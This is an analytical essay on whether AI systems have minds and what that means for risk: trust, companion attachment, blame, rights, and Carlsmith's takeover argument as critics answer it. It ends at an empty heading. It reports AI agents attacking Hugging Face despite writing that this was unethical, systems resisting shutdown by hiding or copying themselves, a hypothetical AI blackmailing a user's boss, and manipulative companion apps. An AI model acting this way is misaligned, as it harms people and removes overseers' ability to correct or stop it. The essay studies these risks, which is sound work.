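*Three frameworks for AI mentality* cites a survey in which about a third of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries said they had at some point believed their chatbot was conscious. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 American adults in the summer of 2024 to rate ChatGPT from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100 ("clearly has"). A majority (57%) chose a rating above 1, but many of them were conceding a remote possibility, since the median rating was 6.

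*Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) says that someone who calls a chatbot conscious may believe it or only be going along with the statement. Some people certainly believe it. In 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine sought a lawyer for the company's language model LaMDA, and he lost his job after going public. Some well-informed people also take the idea seriously. ScienceAlert's *Is AI Conscious?* (May 2026) reported that the biologist Richard Dawkins had suggested in an op-ed that Claude may be conscious.

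People seem to judge whether a chatbot is conscious more by its manner than by its knowledge. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes an earlier survey in which reflecting on itself and expressing emotion did more to make a chatbot seem conscious than appearing to know things. Even saying "I might be wrong" makes a chatbot seem more conscious, according to work cited in *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*. This is a problem for developers, who have good reasons to want a chatbot to admit uncertainty.

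It is less clear how much changing the design would help. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) found that an assistant's social style barely changed how much of a mind users attributed to it, while nine of thirteen user characteristics led users to attribute more of a mind to it. But the users in the study were language models playing people, so the result is at best weak evidence about real users.

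### Trust in advice

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming also tested whether these beliefs change behaviour. Participants said which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, and could switch after seeing what they took to be ChatGPT's answer. The answers came from earlier participants and were right 62% of the time, about as often as the participants' own. When the answer they saw differed from theirs, participants switched 58% of the time.

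People who rated ChatGPT as more conscious said they trusted it more in general (a correlation of 0.25, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), but they did not switch more often. The correlation with switching was −0.10, and the statistical evidence against a positive link was strong. People who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence, meaning capacities such as memory, reasoning and planning, did switch more often. Among those who credited it with almost no feelings, each extra 10 points of attributed intelligence went with about 3 percentage points more switching.

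The study can't show that these beliefs caused the switching. It also used trivia questions, and Colombatto and colleagues point out that attributing feelings to a chatbot might matter more when someone asks about a marriage. Still, the study is evidence against the simple explanation that people obey a chatbot because they believe it is conscious. Beliefs about intelligence are largely beliefs about capability, and people can overrate the capability of something they know has no mind. Hospitals, for example, relied on Epic's sepsis tool without thinking it had a mind.

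People do rely too much on AI systems, whatever the cause. Freire and colleagues review three experiments by Shaw and Nave, in which 1,372 people could consult an AI assistant while solving puzzles designed to have tempting wrong answers. Good advice improved their scores, but faulty advice left them with lower scores than people who had no assistant. Consulting the assistant made them more confident even when it had misled them. Shaw and Nave didn't test whether people would have relied even more on a more humanlike assistant.

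The philosopher Shannon Vallor is concerned about people taking moral advice from AI. In *The AI Mirror* (2024) she compares AI systems to mirrors, because they reflect patterns in what people have already said and done and have no point of view of their own. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to forgive his brother gets a blend of past human judgements, from something that has no stake in the answer and can't take responsibility for it. In earlier work Vallor warned of "moral deskilling". People acquire good judgement by making hard choices and living with the results, so they may lose it if machines make those choices for them.

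According to the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University, 53% of Americans who use AI for emotional or social purposes turn to it for advice on difficult situations with other people. But asking for advice isn't the same as handing over the decision, and people have long consulted priests and advice columnists without losing their judgement. The deskilling argument would also hold if the machine were wise, since a person who always defers to a wise friend gets no practice in making decisions either. Of the two arguments, only the mirror argument depends on the view that AI systems have no minds, goals or agency.

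Misplaced trust could contribute to a catastrophe if, for example, a commander reading a missile warning trusted the machine. The false belief would make an accident more likely, but the weapons would cause the damage. Vallor's worry is more relevant to gradual disempowerment, because people who have stopped exercising judgement will find it hard to notice that they have lost control.

### Attachment and counterfeit people

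*The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 Americans who use AI for emotional or social purposes. Such users made up about 27% of the online adults in the wider sample. Of these users, 36% agreed that AI cares about their well-being, or roughly one in ten online adults. About a quarter (24%) expected to miss these personal conversations a lot if they had to give them up, as did 44% of the heaviest users. Fifteen per cent said that AI sometimes seemed to make them feel less in touch with reality. A Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026 found that only one in ten used chatbots for emotional support, so the estimated size of this group depends a good deal on how the question is worded.

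Attachment isn't always harmful, and some users report relief from loneliness. Yutong Zhang and colleagues studied 1,131 users of the companion app Character.AI and found that those who used it for company tended to have lower well-being. People with fewer friends were also more likely to use it that way, so loneliness may explain both the use and the lower well-being. The role of false belief is clearer in Laestadius and colleagues' analysis of 582 posts about the companion app Replika. Some users thought the chatbot had feelings and needs, and occasionally put those needs before their own. The posts came from a Reddit forum and concerned mental health, so they can't show how common this is.

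Companies can exploit such feelings. De Freitas and colleagues found companion apps that used manipulative messages to keep people talking after they had tried to leave. One app they examined, Flourish, didn't do this, so it is a design choice. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found in a poll that 22% of people who use language models had at some time felt manipulated.

Daniel Dennett feared manipulation on a much larger scale. In a 2023 essay for The Atlantic, quoted in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, he called programs that pass for human beings "counterfeit people" and "the most dangerous artifacts in human history". He argued that even if everyone learned to expose the fakes, the constant need to check would badly damage trust between real people. He also argued that democracy depends on citizens giving their consent based on accurate information. Whoever controls counterfeit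 people can exploit citizens' fears until they accept policies that make them even easier to manipulate, or until they stop paying attention altogether. Dennett added that counterfeit people, unlike nuclear bombs, can reproduce and therefore evolve.

Dennett wanted the law to treat fake people somewhat like fake money. It would ban making them or passing them on, with severe penalties for removing the digital watermark that identified them as fake. Their makers would be liable for any misuse.

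Several readers on Daily Nous thought Dennett had contradicted himself. He had spent decades arguing that we may treat a system as having beliefs whenever this helps us predict it, so they asked why we shouldn't treat counterfeit people as real. Another reader answered that Dennett never equated having beliefs with being a person. A program might have beliefs and still not be entitled to pose as a human being. This answer is right, and it shows that the danger Dennett described doesn't depend entirely on programs lacking minds, because even a program with a rich inner life would deceive people if it claimed to be human.

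A watermark identifying AI output would help against fraud by programs posing as people, but not much against attachment, because people who use companion apps already know they are talking to a machine. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review that found users consistently ascribe beliefs, intentions and goals to systems they acknowledge have none.

Dennett doesn't show that manipulation could go as far as he feared. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, most of AI's effect on political opinions had worn off within months. A companion that talks to someone every day could keep renewing the effect, but nobody seems to have tested this over years. Even then, some person or group would have to direct the persuasion. Counterfeit people are best seen as a tool for concentrating power. Such a tool could make a tyranny easier to set up without being enough to make it permanent.

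### Blaming the machine

In 2022 Air Canada's website chatbot gave a customer, Jake Moffatt, wrong information about discounts for bereaved travellers. When he claimed the money back, the airline argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered Air Canada to pay him.

The tribunal rejected the excuse, but other people may accept it. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) cites an experiment by Kneer and Stuart in which people's willingness to blame a harmful robot depended on whether it seemed to understand the minds of others. Freire and colleagues cite Petersen and Almor's finding that describing AI as an agent or as an instrument affects how people divide responsibility between the system and its creators. These findings support the critics who objected to calling OpenAI's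 agents "rogue" after the Hugging Face intrusion, though blame assigned in an experiment has no consequences for a company.

If the deflationary view is right, blaming the machine for an accident achieves nothing, because it can't pay damages or feel ashamed, and the company is left with less reason to be careful. Narayanan and Kapoor propose making companies bear the cost of their accidents, but this won't work if companies can shift the blame to software. Shifting blame can't cause a catastrophe unless something else also fails, but it could make accidents of every size more frequent. Inside an organisation, saying "the AI decided" can have a similar effect, because no manager then has to defend the decision.

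### Rights and the off switch

Anil Seth (2025) expects that people will soon be unable to avoid the impression that AI systems are conscious. He borrows a test from Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina*, which a machine passes if a person feels that it is conscious while knowing that it is a machine. Seth compares this impression to a visual illusion, which doesn't go away when someone explains it.

Seth thinks this illusion would do harm whether people gave in to it or overrode it. They might give in, and care less about creatures that can actually suffer, such as animals, because they care about machines. Or they might treat machines as slaves even though the machines still seem to have feelings, which could harden people to the suffering of others. Both harms are plausible, but Seth takes his examples from science fiction, and concern for one group doesn't always reduce concern for another.

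Caring for a program as if it were a person matters most for catastrophic risk if it stops people from shutting down a dangerous system. In a mild precedent, OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers within days after users protested. Many just preferred its style, but others described losing a friend. OpenAI retired the model in February 2026, so users' attachment only delayed its removal.

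Legal rights would be harder to override than customer complaints. If a court had to hear a system's case before anyone could turn it off, a fault could spread during the hearing. Not every protection would delay a shutdown, though. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but it can stop running any of them and still keep the stored copy.

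Giving programs property and voting rights would be far more dangerous, because programs are easy to copy. If each copy had a vote, whoever ran the most copies could outvote everyone else, and the human minority could never repeal the law that gave programs the vote. The programs wouldn't need goals, since their operators could tell them how to vote. This is the only harm from false belief in machine minds that could plausibly cause a lasting loss of human control largely by itself.

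It is also the least likely at present. In a June 2026 poll of 2,585 Americans, reported in The Lion's *Poll* (2026), 77% of registered voters said that AI should always be treated as a tool. Only 11% thought that advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. Among people aged 18 to 29, support was 21%, so opinion could shift as they get older. Utah passed a law in 2024 that forbids state bodies to recognise AI as a legal person.

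### If the denial is wrong

The opposite mistake is to deny that machines can suffer. If some can, this mistake could cause suffering on an enormous scale, because each copy of such a machine would be another victim. Seth considers this more disquieting than the chance that conscious machines would be harder to control, even though he doubts that computation alone can produce consciousness. He warns that such suffering might begin in countless server farms without anyone recognising it. It could be a moral disaster as large as an existential catastrophe for humanity, though it wouldn't be one itself.

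People who are unsure whether AI systems have minds can take precautions short of granting them full rights. A company could avoid training models to produce signs of distress, or let a chatbot end an abusive conversation, and little would be lost if the systems turned out to have no minds. Neither precaution stops anyone from shutting a system down. Giving AI systems votes would be very harmful if they have no minds, and perhaps impossible to undo.

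Refusing to use mental language can also lead to bad predictions. A manager who believes an AI agent is "just autocomplete" may give it wide permissions without asking what it will do when a password blocks it, a question that a colleague who thinks of it as a determined employee would ask. But comparing it to an employee can also give false comfort, since the Hugging Face agents went ahead despite the scruples they had written down.

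## Machine takeover: what depends on goals and what on minds

Critics who accuse AI researchers of mistaking machines for people are usually talking about takeover. In a takeover, AI systems gain power nobody meant to give them and keep it when people try to take it back. Such systems are hard to describe without saying what they want. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides the argument for takeover risk into six premises, so we can check each one for hidden claims about minds.

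### Six premises

The argument concerns systems that can plan, have strategic awareness, and have advanced capability at tasks that bring power. Such a system's model of the world would roughly predict what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. Carlsmith asks how likely all six premises are to come true by 2070.

| Premise | Without mental words |
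|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build systems with all three properties. | It becomes possible and affordable to build systems that do these tasks better than anyone and whose actions vary with their likely effects, including effects on the system's own access to money and computers. |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them. | The same, since the incentives belong to people. |
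| 3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but look good enough to deploy. | It is much harder to prevent unintended gains of power on every possible input than to build a system that looks good enough to deploy. |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways, causing, say, over $1 trillion of damage. | Some deployed systems gain or keep access their designers didn't intend, with the same damage. |
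| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | People can no longer undo those gains. |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe. | The same, since this is a judgement about humanity's future. |

"Awareness", which sounds like the most mental of the three properties, can be described as behaviour that testers can measure. Hadshar uses a related premise, that some systems will know what they are and can tell whether developers are still training them. Without the mental words, this means that a system behaves differently when its inputs indicate a test than when they indicate ordinary use.

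Planning doesn't have to happen inside any one program either. Carlsmith imagines a company that automates its chief executive's job with several systems. One generates plans, another predicts how much each plan would earn, a third predicts whether human judges would find it legal and ethical, and a fourth splits plans into tasks. None of them needs earnings as its objective, but together they plan how the company can earn money. A critic could correctly conclude that no single system is an agent and still know little about what the combination will do.

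Carlsmith's main argument for the second premise is that planning is useful, since many valuable jobs seem to need it. He would be substantially reassured by evidence that other kinds of system could do these jobs as well. He also warns that people have often been wrong about which abilities a machine needs for a task. Companies have since begun selling AI agents, which supports the premise, at least for planning.

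The third premise doesn't require a system that schemes. Suppose developers train a program to reach the exit of a maze, and a green arrow marks the exit in every training maze. The program may learn to go to green arrows instead of the exit. Tests on those mazes wouldn't reveal the mistake, but the program would go to the arrow in a maze where the arrow was somewhere else.

Whether AI systems have minds matters most to the sixth premise, where the deflationary view that they don't makes the argument stronger. Thorstad (2026), a critic of the argument, mentions in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that someone could deny that a future without humanity would be a catastrophe, because our replacements might be wiser and more numerous. That possibility is much less consoling if the replacements have no minds.

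### Three meanings of "goal"

The word "goal" can mean a felt desire, such as a thirsty person's longing for water. It can also mean an inner representation of an outcome that guides action, like the destination stored in a car's navigation system. Or it can mean only goal-like behaviour, a stable tendency to reach an outcome by another means when the first one fails.

None of the six premises refers to feelings. Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* made an earlier version of the argument famous, took no position on whether such a machine would be conscious. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) points out that he also called it irrelevant to his concerns whether the machine would have "true intentionality", meaning thoughts that are genuinely about something.

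Inner representations are harder to set aside, because Carlsmith's definition of planning mentions models and objectives. But he requires only that a system do something close enough to planning to justify the same predictions. AlphaGo meets that standard, but a thermostat or a ball rolling downhill doesn't. In a footnote he restates the argument without objectives. Suppose a system brings about a certain type of outcome in many complicated situations, and we should expect it to do so in a new one. If gaining power there would promote that outcome, he argues, we should expect the system to gain power.

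Carlsmith thinks the argument is stronger when it assumes planning, and the navigation example shows why. A driver with a map can get round an unfamiliar road closure, while a driver who has only memorised a list of turns is stuck. Evidence that a system doesn't represent its goal internally would therefore be a reason to doubt that its behaviour carries over to new situations. That evidence wouldn't be conclusive, because a long enough list of turns covers many closures, and a model trained on a vast number of tasks may have learned the equivalent of a very long list.

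A deflationary view is a reason to think takeover is less likely only if it also implies that AI systems won't act as if they had goals. Some views do imply this. Someone who thinks LLMs only recombine memorised text, for example, should expect them to become incoherent when a task is unlike anything in their training. But the claim that LLMs only multiply matrices doesn't imply anything about whether they will act as if they had goals.

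### From useful to pursued

The fourth premise depends on instrumental convergence, the claim that some means are useful for almost any goal, so capable systems will tend to pursue them. Commonly cited examples include staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged, improving one's abilities and acquiring resources. Carlsmith cites a small demonstration in which OpenAI trained two teams of programs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space. The programs were rewarded only for staying hidden or for finding the hiders, but the hiders learned to seize the ramps that seekers could use to get over their walls. They didn't need minds to do this. However, a developer worried about power-seeking would train them to leave the ramps alone, and nobody did that here.

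Thorstad separates three claims that defenders of instrumental convergence often treat as one. The first is that power would help to achieve a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue it. The third is that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The argument for takeover depends on the third claim, and Thorstad argues that its leading defences don't establish it. He says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

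His distinction doesn't depend on mental words. A system won't necessarily use a means just because it would work. A chess program, for example, doesn't stop anyone from unplugging the computer. Carlsmith answers a similar objection by saying that people often leave power alone because it is hard to get. Few devote themselves to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. That is a good reason to expect more power-seeking from systems that can gain power easily, but far fewer people would cross the street to disempower everyone else.

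Some researchers have tried to prove instrumental convergence mathematically. The best-known theorems, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, rely on counting the ways to reassign rewards among the states an agent could reach. As a simplified example, suppose a system can end up in any of ten states, nine of which require it to stay on and one in which it is off. If we assign ten different rewards to these states in every possible way, the highest reward falls on one of the nine in 90% of cases. In that sense, most ways of assigning the rewards favour avoiding shutdown.

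Thorstad replies with a thought experiment called Dreamland, in which he replaces the off state with a network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the system can't leave once it enters. If the network has 91 states, 91% of the reward shuffles favour entering it. If this is no reason to think that a real system would enter such a network, the first count was no reason to think that it would resist shutdown. Developers don't choose a system's rewards by shuffling them, so such counts are weak evidence of what training will produce.

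Thorstad is less convincing about language models. He told GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone alive with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so even though they wrote that it was unethical. A model's answer about an imaginary case is weak evidence of what it will do when it has real tools and a task it can't finish without acting unethically. Thorstad is still right that no known case of a system learning the wrong goal comes close to the scale the argument requires.

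### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon say that the standard argument for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. They reconstruct it as combining the premise that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think the first premise is true of general intelligence, meaning human intelligence to a greater degree, while the orthogonality thesis is true of instrumental intelligence, meaning skill at finding means to a given end. A system with general intelligence could reflect on an absurd goal and give it up, as people sometimes do. A system with only instrumental intelligence may be like a chess program, which has no information about anything beyond the board, and it is unclear how such a program would escape human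 control.

This is a good objection to any argument that goes straight from "much cleverer than us" to "out of control". Carlsmith mostly avoids it. He says his argument depends very little on the word "intelligence", and he lists particular abilities instead. One of them is strategic awareness, which AlphaGo lacks because its model covers only the board. A system whose model includes computers, money and the people who can switch it off has what the chess program lacks, and it could have this without assessing whether its objective was worthwhile.

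Müller and Cannon's point about reflection also doesn't establish their conclusion, because the argument for takeover requires only that some systems don't revise their goals after thinking about them. People sometimes do, which suggests only that a generally intelligent machine could. In behavioural terms, a system reflects when it produces an assessment of its own objective, and the risk depends on how often its actions then change.

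Müller and Cannon accept that instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly.

### Steady pursuit or a hot mess

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by being muddled. They gave models each task about 30 times or more and split the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

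Bias measures how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. "Error-incoherence" is the share of error that comes from variance, on a scale from 0 to 1. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included exam questions, 500 software repairs and questions about topics such as self-preservation.

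Models' errors were more incoherent when the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Hard questions take longer, but that doesn't fully explain the pattern. When Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question at the median length, the longer answers were about as accurate as the shorter ones but much more incoherent. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

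In another experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models grew from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that they learned which point to move towards sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AI to sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but to be less likely to consistently pursue a misaligned goal. A deflationist needs this kind of evidence because it is about behaviour. However, their measure compares separate runs, whereas goal-like behaviour is persistence within a single run. The table applies the squared-error version of the measure to a question with four options.

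| Answers over many runs | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong answer | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Random guesses among all four | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |
| Right 80% of the time, otherwise always the same wrong answer | 0.08 | 0.32 | 80% |
| Right 99% of the time, otherwise always the same wrong answer | 0.0002 | 0.0198 | 99% |

The system in the last row always makes the same mistake when it errs, but its errors count as far more incoherent than random guessing. If its rare errors were spread evenly over the three wrong answers, the figure would rise only slightly, to 99.3%. A system that behaved well in 99 runs and spent the hundredth steadily copying itself to other computers would also look incoherent by this measure. The experiments are good evidence that long tasks make models less predictable, but they can't rule out misbehaviour that is rare and persistent.

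However, the paper also found that some methods reduced incoherence. Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced variance in proportion to the number averaged, which made the remaining errors more coherent. Larger reasoning budgets also reduced incoherence slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Developers might build similar error correction into agents, although Hägele and colleagues note that an agent often can't undo its actions and try again. They also chose tasks with clear right answers, for which they thought the training objective was sound. Where the objective is faulty, they worry that consistent error will become the main kind of error as models improve.

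The frontier models tested date from the first half of 2025. Later ones such as GPT-5.6 Sol seem able to complete much longer tasks, though METR's estimates for it aren't robust. In the Hugging Face attack, nearly all the agents active on the message board joined in, so there was very little variance in their behavior. But they were reading each other's messages, so their choices weren't independent. One attack during a badly designed test also can't show how agents usually behave.

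### An aim to cause extinction

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025, examined nuclear war, engineered pathogens and malicious geoengineering (deliberate tampering with the climate) as ways AI might help end humanity. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, the researchers found extinction possible but extremely difficult to bring about, and considered pandemics a bigger threat than nuclear war or climate change. A RAND scientist writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that he finds pandemics and nuclear war more tangible concerns than AI doom.

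The Sociable, a technology news site, reports that the study found AI unlikely, at present, to wipe out humanity on its own. It could still cause considerable devastation if someone programmed it to do so, gave it enough access to critical systems and let it make decisions. Because people supply the aim, this case is close to ordinary misuse and doesn't require the machine to have a mind.

Carlsmith's argument doesn't require an AI system to aim at extinction, or even at harming anyone. In his account, power is a means to whatever else the system tends to bring about, and people who have permanently lost power may still be alive. Evidence that killing everyone is very hard therefore counts more against extinction, one possible result of a takeover, than against takeover itself.

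### Resistance to correction

Goal-like behaviour can make a problem harder to correct after people notice it. Carlsmith contrasts takeover with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to avoid being cleaned up. He also imagines an AI system that runs an electricity grid and, during certain storms, supplies only one of two towns. That could be very harmful, but engineers could take the system off the grid and repair it. The same fault would be much more dangerous if the system also broke into other computers to improve its service to the favoured town, or blocked the engineers' access.

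A harmful system that resists removal can be much more likely to keep running. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people have a 50% chance each month of removing a system. The chance that it is still running after a year is then 1 in 4,096. If it hides or copies itself, and so cuts their monthly chance to 5%, its chance of lasting the year rises to 54%. Resistance could therefore turn a temporary harm into a lasting one. Accidents and faulty measures rarely do permanent damage because people can usually put things right. A hot mess would probably be bad at resisting, because it would have to go a whole year without a conspicuous mistake to stay hidden that long.

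Carlsmith accepts that pathogens and computer viruses are a closer comparison than contamination, since they have been optimised to spread, although they lack the planning he worries about. They also show that something without a mind can be very hard to get rid of.

Resistance takes time and access, and developers can limit both without deciding whether the system has a mind or goals. Carlsmith considers giving systems short-term objectives, which leave less time to gain power and use it. He also considers specialised systems, such as one skilled at cancer research but not at hacking or persuasion. Specialisation has commercial advantages, but short-term objectives will be harder to sell because customers will also want systems that can run a factory or a company for years.

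## Which dangers the sceptics accept

People who deny that AI systems have minds disagree about how dangerous AI is. At least one well-known sceptic thinks humanity could use it to destroy itself. Others expect serious harm but not extinction, usually because they doubt what machines can do or trust people to stay in control of them.

### Human folly

Jaron Lanier, who works at Microsoft, has argued for more than a decade that there is no such thing as AI. He sees a chatbot as a new way for people to collaborate. It recombines what millions of them have written, and calling the result a creature hides their contribution. In USC Annenberg's *Artificial Intelligence gets better when you turn it upside down*, he grants that describing AI as a creature and describing it as a collaboration are technically equivalent. He told UnHerd in 2023 that whether anyone else has inner experience is a matter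 of faith, and that it is more useful to put that faith in people than in machines. He is therefore largely advising people how to think about AI, and he doesn't call it safe.

In the same interview he said "I'm not anti-doomist", adding that we could "confuse ourselves into extinction with our own code". He thinks very simple social media algorithms changed politics by making people slightly more vain, paranoid and irritable, and that newer AI could do worse. Futurism's *Insanity Nexus* quotes him as saying that our extinction might come from fake news that AI produces faster, more cheaply and on a greater scale.

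Lanier (2014), in *The Myth Of AI*, uses a thought experiment to explain why he would rather not talk about what machines want. He imagines that anyone can cheaply 3D-print small drones that kill people, and compares terrorists or disaffected teenagers sending them out with a program doing so. Lanier says the danger comes almost entirely from the drone, which he calls the actuator, rather than from whoever or whatever directs it. He argues that worrying about the program lets engineers avoid the harder political problem of stopping people from making such drones.

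Lanier is right that controlling the drones would help whether teenagers or a program ran the attack. But the police can arrest teenagers, while a program that copied itself and found another printer whenever someone blocked the one it was using would be harder to stop. Lanier also relied on the fact that no algorithm in 2014 was good enough to run such an attack, but that was a claim about capability, which he made only "for the time being".

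He stops short of predicting disaster because he thinks it would happen only if people overrated the software, and they can choose not to. He compares AI to the Boeing 737 Max, whose flight-control software played a part in two crashes that killed hundreds of people. He blames the way Boeing sold the aircraft, trained pilots and withheld information more than the software. For similar reasons, he didn't sign the open letter of March 2023 that called for a pause in AI development. He thought the letter treated AI as an alien entity, which nobody would know how to regulate.

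Some of Lanier's examples don't support the claim that disaster requires people to overrate the software. Fake news can deceive readers who don't know that a program wrote it, and the teenagers with drones needn't believe anything about AI. His view seems not to have changed. Brown University's *Jaron Lanier says people are thinking about AI all wrong* (2026) describes an April lecture in which he still objected to talking about AI as a thing that acts. According to Existential Hope's *The best AI future nobody is talking about*, he has also proposed a safety method inspired by multi-factor authentication, which asks for more than one proof of identity at login.

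### Harm that is already happening

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna are more dismissive of the risk of extinction. In *The AI Con* (2025), they treat "AI" as a marketing term and chatbots as machines that produce synthetic text. They think people who promise an AI-run paradise and people who fear extinction share a false belief about how powerful these machines are becoming.

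They nevertheless accept many dangers. In a 2023 essay for Scientific American they named wrongful arrests, wider surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography. In their book they add worse jobs and worse public services, as managers replace trained people with software that does the work badly. The novelist and activist Cory Doctorow, who has a similar worry, often says that AI can't do your job, but a salesman can persuade your boss to replace you with it anyway. *AI doomerism is misplaced* (Farah, 2026) reports his argument that AI's dominance is not inevitable and that it matters how people fight back.

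These harms can ruin lives, and they require only poor software and an employer or police force willing to use it. Bender and Hanna don't extend their warnings to extinction, because they don't think today's systems are on the way to the abilities that extinction scenarios assume.

They also object that talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI is harming now. When the pause letter appeared, Bender, Timnit Gebru and their two co-authors on the "stochastic parrots" paper replied that the harms come from what people and companies do. They named worker exploitation, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power, and warned against being distracted by an imagined utopia or apocalypse. *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) reports Gebru's later view that the companies are attempting "regulatory capture", meaning they want rules that suit them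 instead of liability under existing law.

Three survey experiments with 10,800 people, published by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi in 2025, provide some evidence against the claim about attention. Reading about existential risk made participants more concerned about it but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which worried them more than existential risk throughout. These results are a good answer to the claim that ordinary readers can worry about only one kind of risk at a time. They don't show what happens in a parliament with time for one AI bill, or in a foundation with a fixed budget.

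The charge of regulatory capture is separate from the question of whether a danger is real, because companies could exploit a real danger as easily as an imaginary one. The charge is a reason to look closely at who writes the rules, and people who fear extinction have at least as much reason to do so as sceptics.

A writer can also object to the word "rogue" and still take the new incidents seriously. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures important issues, but also reports that increasingly concerned researchers are calling for a slowdown.

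### Limits on what machines can do

Some sceptics, including the entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith, argue that a dangerous enough machine can't exist. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), they argue that a machine with general intelligence would have to emulate the human mind and brain. They say these form a complex system, which keeps changing and has no fixed set of parts and rules, and that mathematics can't model such systems well enough to reproduce their behaviour. Since computers can run only mathematical models, they conclude that no computer will ever be generally intelligent. They also deny that a machine could have a will of its own.

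Their first premise is the weakest, since a machine may be able to do what people do without working as people do. They argued in the book, published a few months before ChatGPT, that machines would not master human language. They could reply that they meant something stricter than fluent conversation, but a stricter standard makes the argument less relevant to risk. Even if the argument succeeds, it rules out only machines with general intelligence, not a narrower program that helps someone design a pathogen or trading software that nobody can stop in time.

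In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the philosopher Francis Heylighen (2026) traces values to organisms' need to keep rebuilding themselves or die. Natural selection gave them inner checks that act before harm becomes fatal, such as the one that makes an animal spit out a bitter, poisonous berry. Competition for food and mates also gave many animals a drive to dominate. Language models have no such history. Their users supply their goals, and if the electricity fails they stop running and do nothing to restore it. Developers select them for being useful, so Heylighen expects them to be submissive.

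This is a reason to think that a language model won't seek power for its own sake. But according to the argument from instrumental convergence, power would be useful for almost any goal, including one that a user supplies. Heylighen responds with two arguments about how intelligence works.

The first argument is that language models learn their knowledge and values together from the same human text. A model asked to design a paperclip factory generates each step as a plausible continuation of the text before it, and people who write about factories don't suggest using human flesh as a raw material. Heylighen puts the probability that the model would suggest this at zero.

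The second is that no system could work out how to pursue a goal such as removing every obstacle, because the number of possible sequences of steps grows exponentially with their length. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns can go 30⁶⁰ (about 4 × 10⁸⁸) ways, more than there are particles in the universe. A 500-word answer using a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. Heylighen concludes that the usual extinction scenarios are "astronomically implausible".

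Success doesn't require examining every possibility, which these numbers show is impossible. Chess programs beat the best human players without looking at 10⁸⁸ games, and Heylighen himself explains that language models write good answers by considering only a few likely next words at a time. A system taking over a data centre would likewise have to get past only the obstacles in its way, and it could look for a way round each one as it came up.

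The first argument is better, because it explains why models rarely propose anything monstrous. But one of Heylighen's own examples counts against it. An AI asked to save its user's job might look for evidence to blackmail the user's boss with. He expects guardrails (training that makes a model reject unethical requests and steps) to prevent this, but admits that people might get round them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also took steps described as unethical in their own written reasoning. Heylighen could answer that developers monitor such systems closely and can retrain them. That is a fair reply, but it relies on human control rather than on anything the machine lacks.

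Heylighen accepts several dangers. Terrorists and criminals may misuse AI, and systems may exploit loopholes in how people measure success. Chatbots that agree with everything users say have already encouraged some users' delusions, and a few of those users have killed themselves. The most serious danger he accepts comes from agents that can copy themselves. If the copies varied, selection would favour those that spread fastest, and the agents might begin to compete with people for electricity. He compares such agents to computer viruses, but says they could be much more dangerous because they could adapt.

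A self-copying program can get out of control without having a mind. Azhar (2026), in *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok*, recalls the worm that the graduate student Robert Tappan Morris released in November 1988. Within a day it had infected some 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet at the time.

### Confidence in human control

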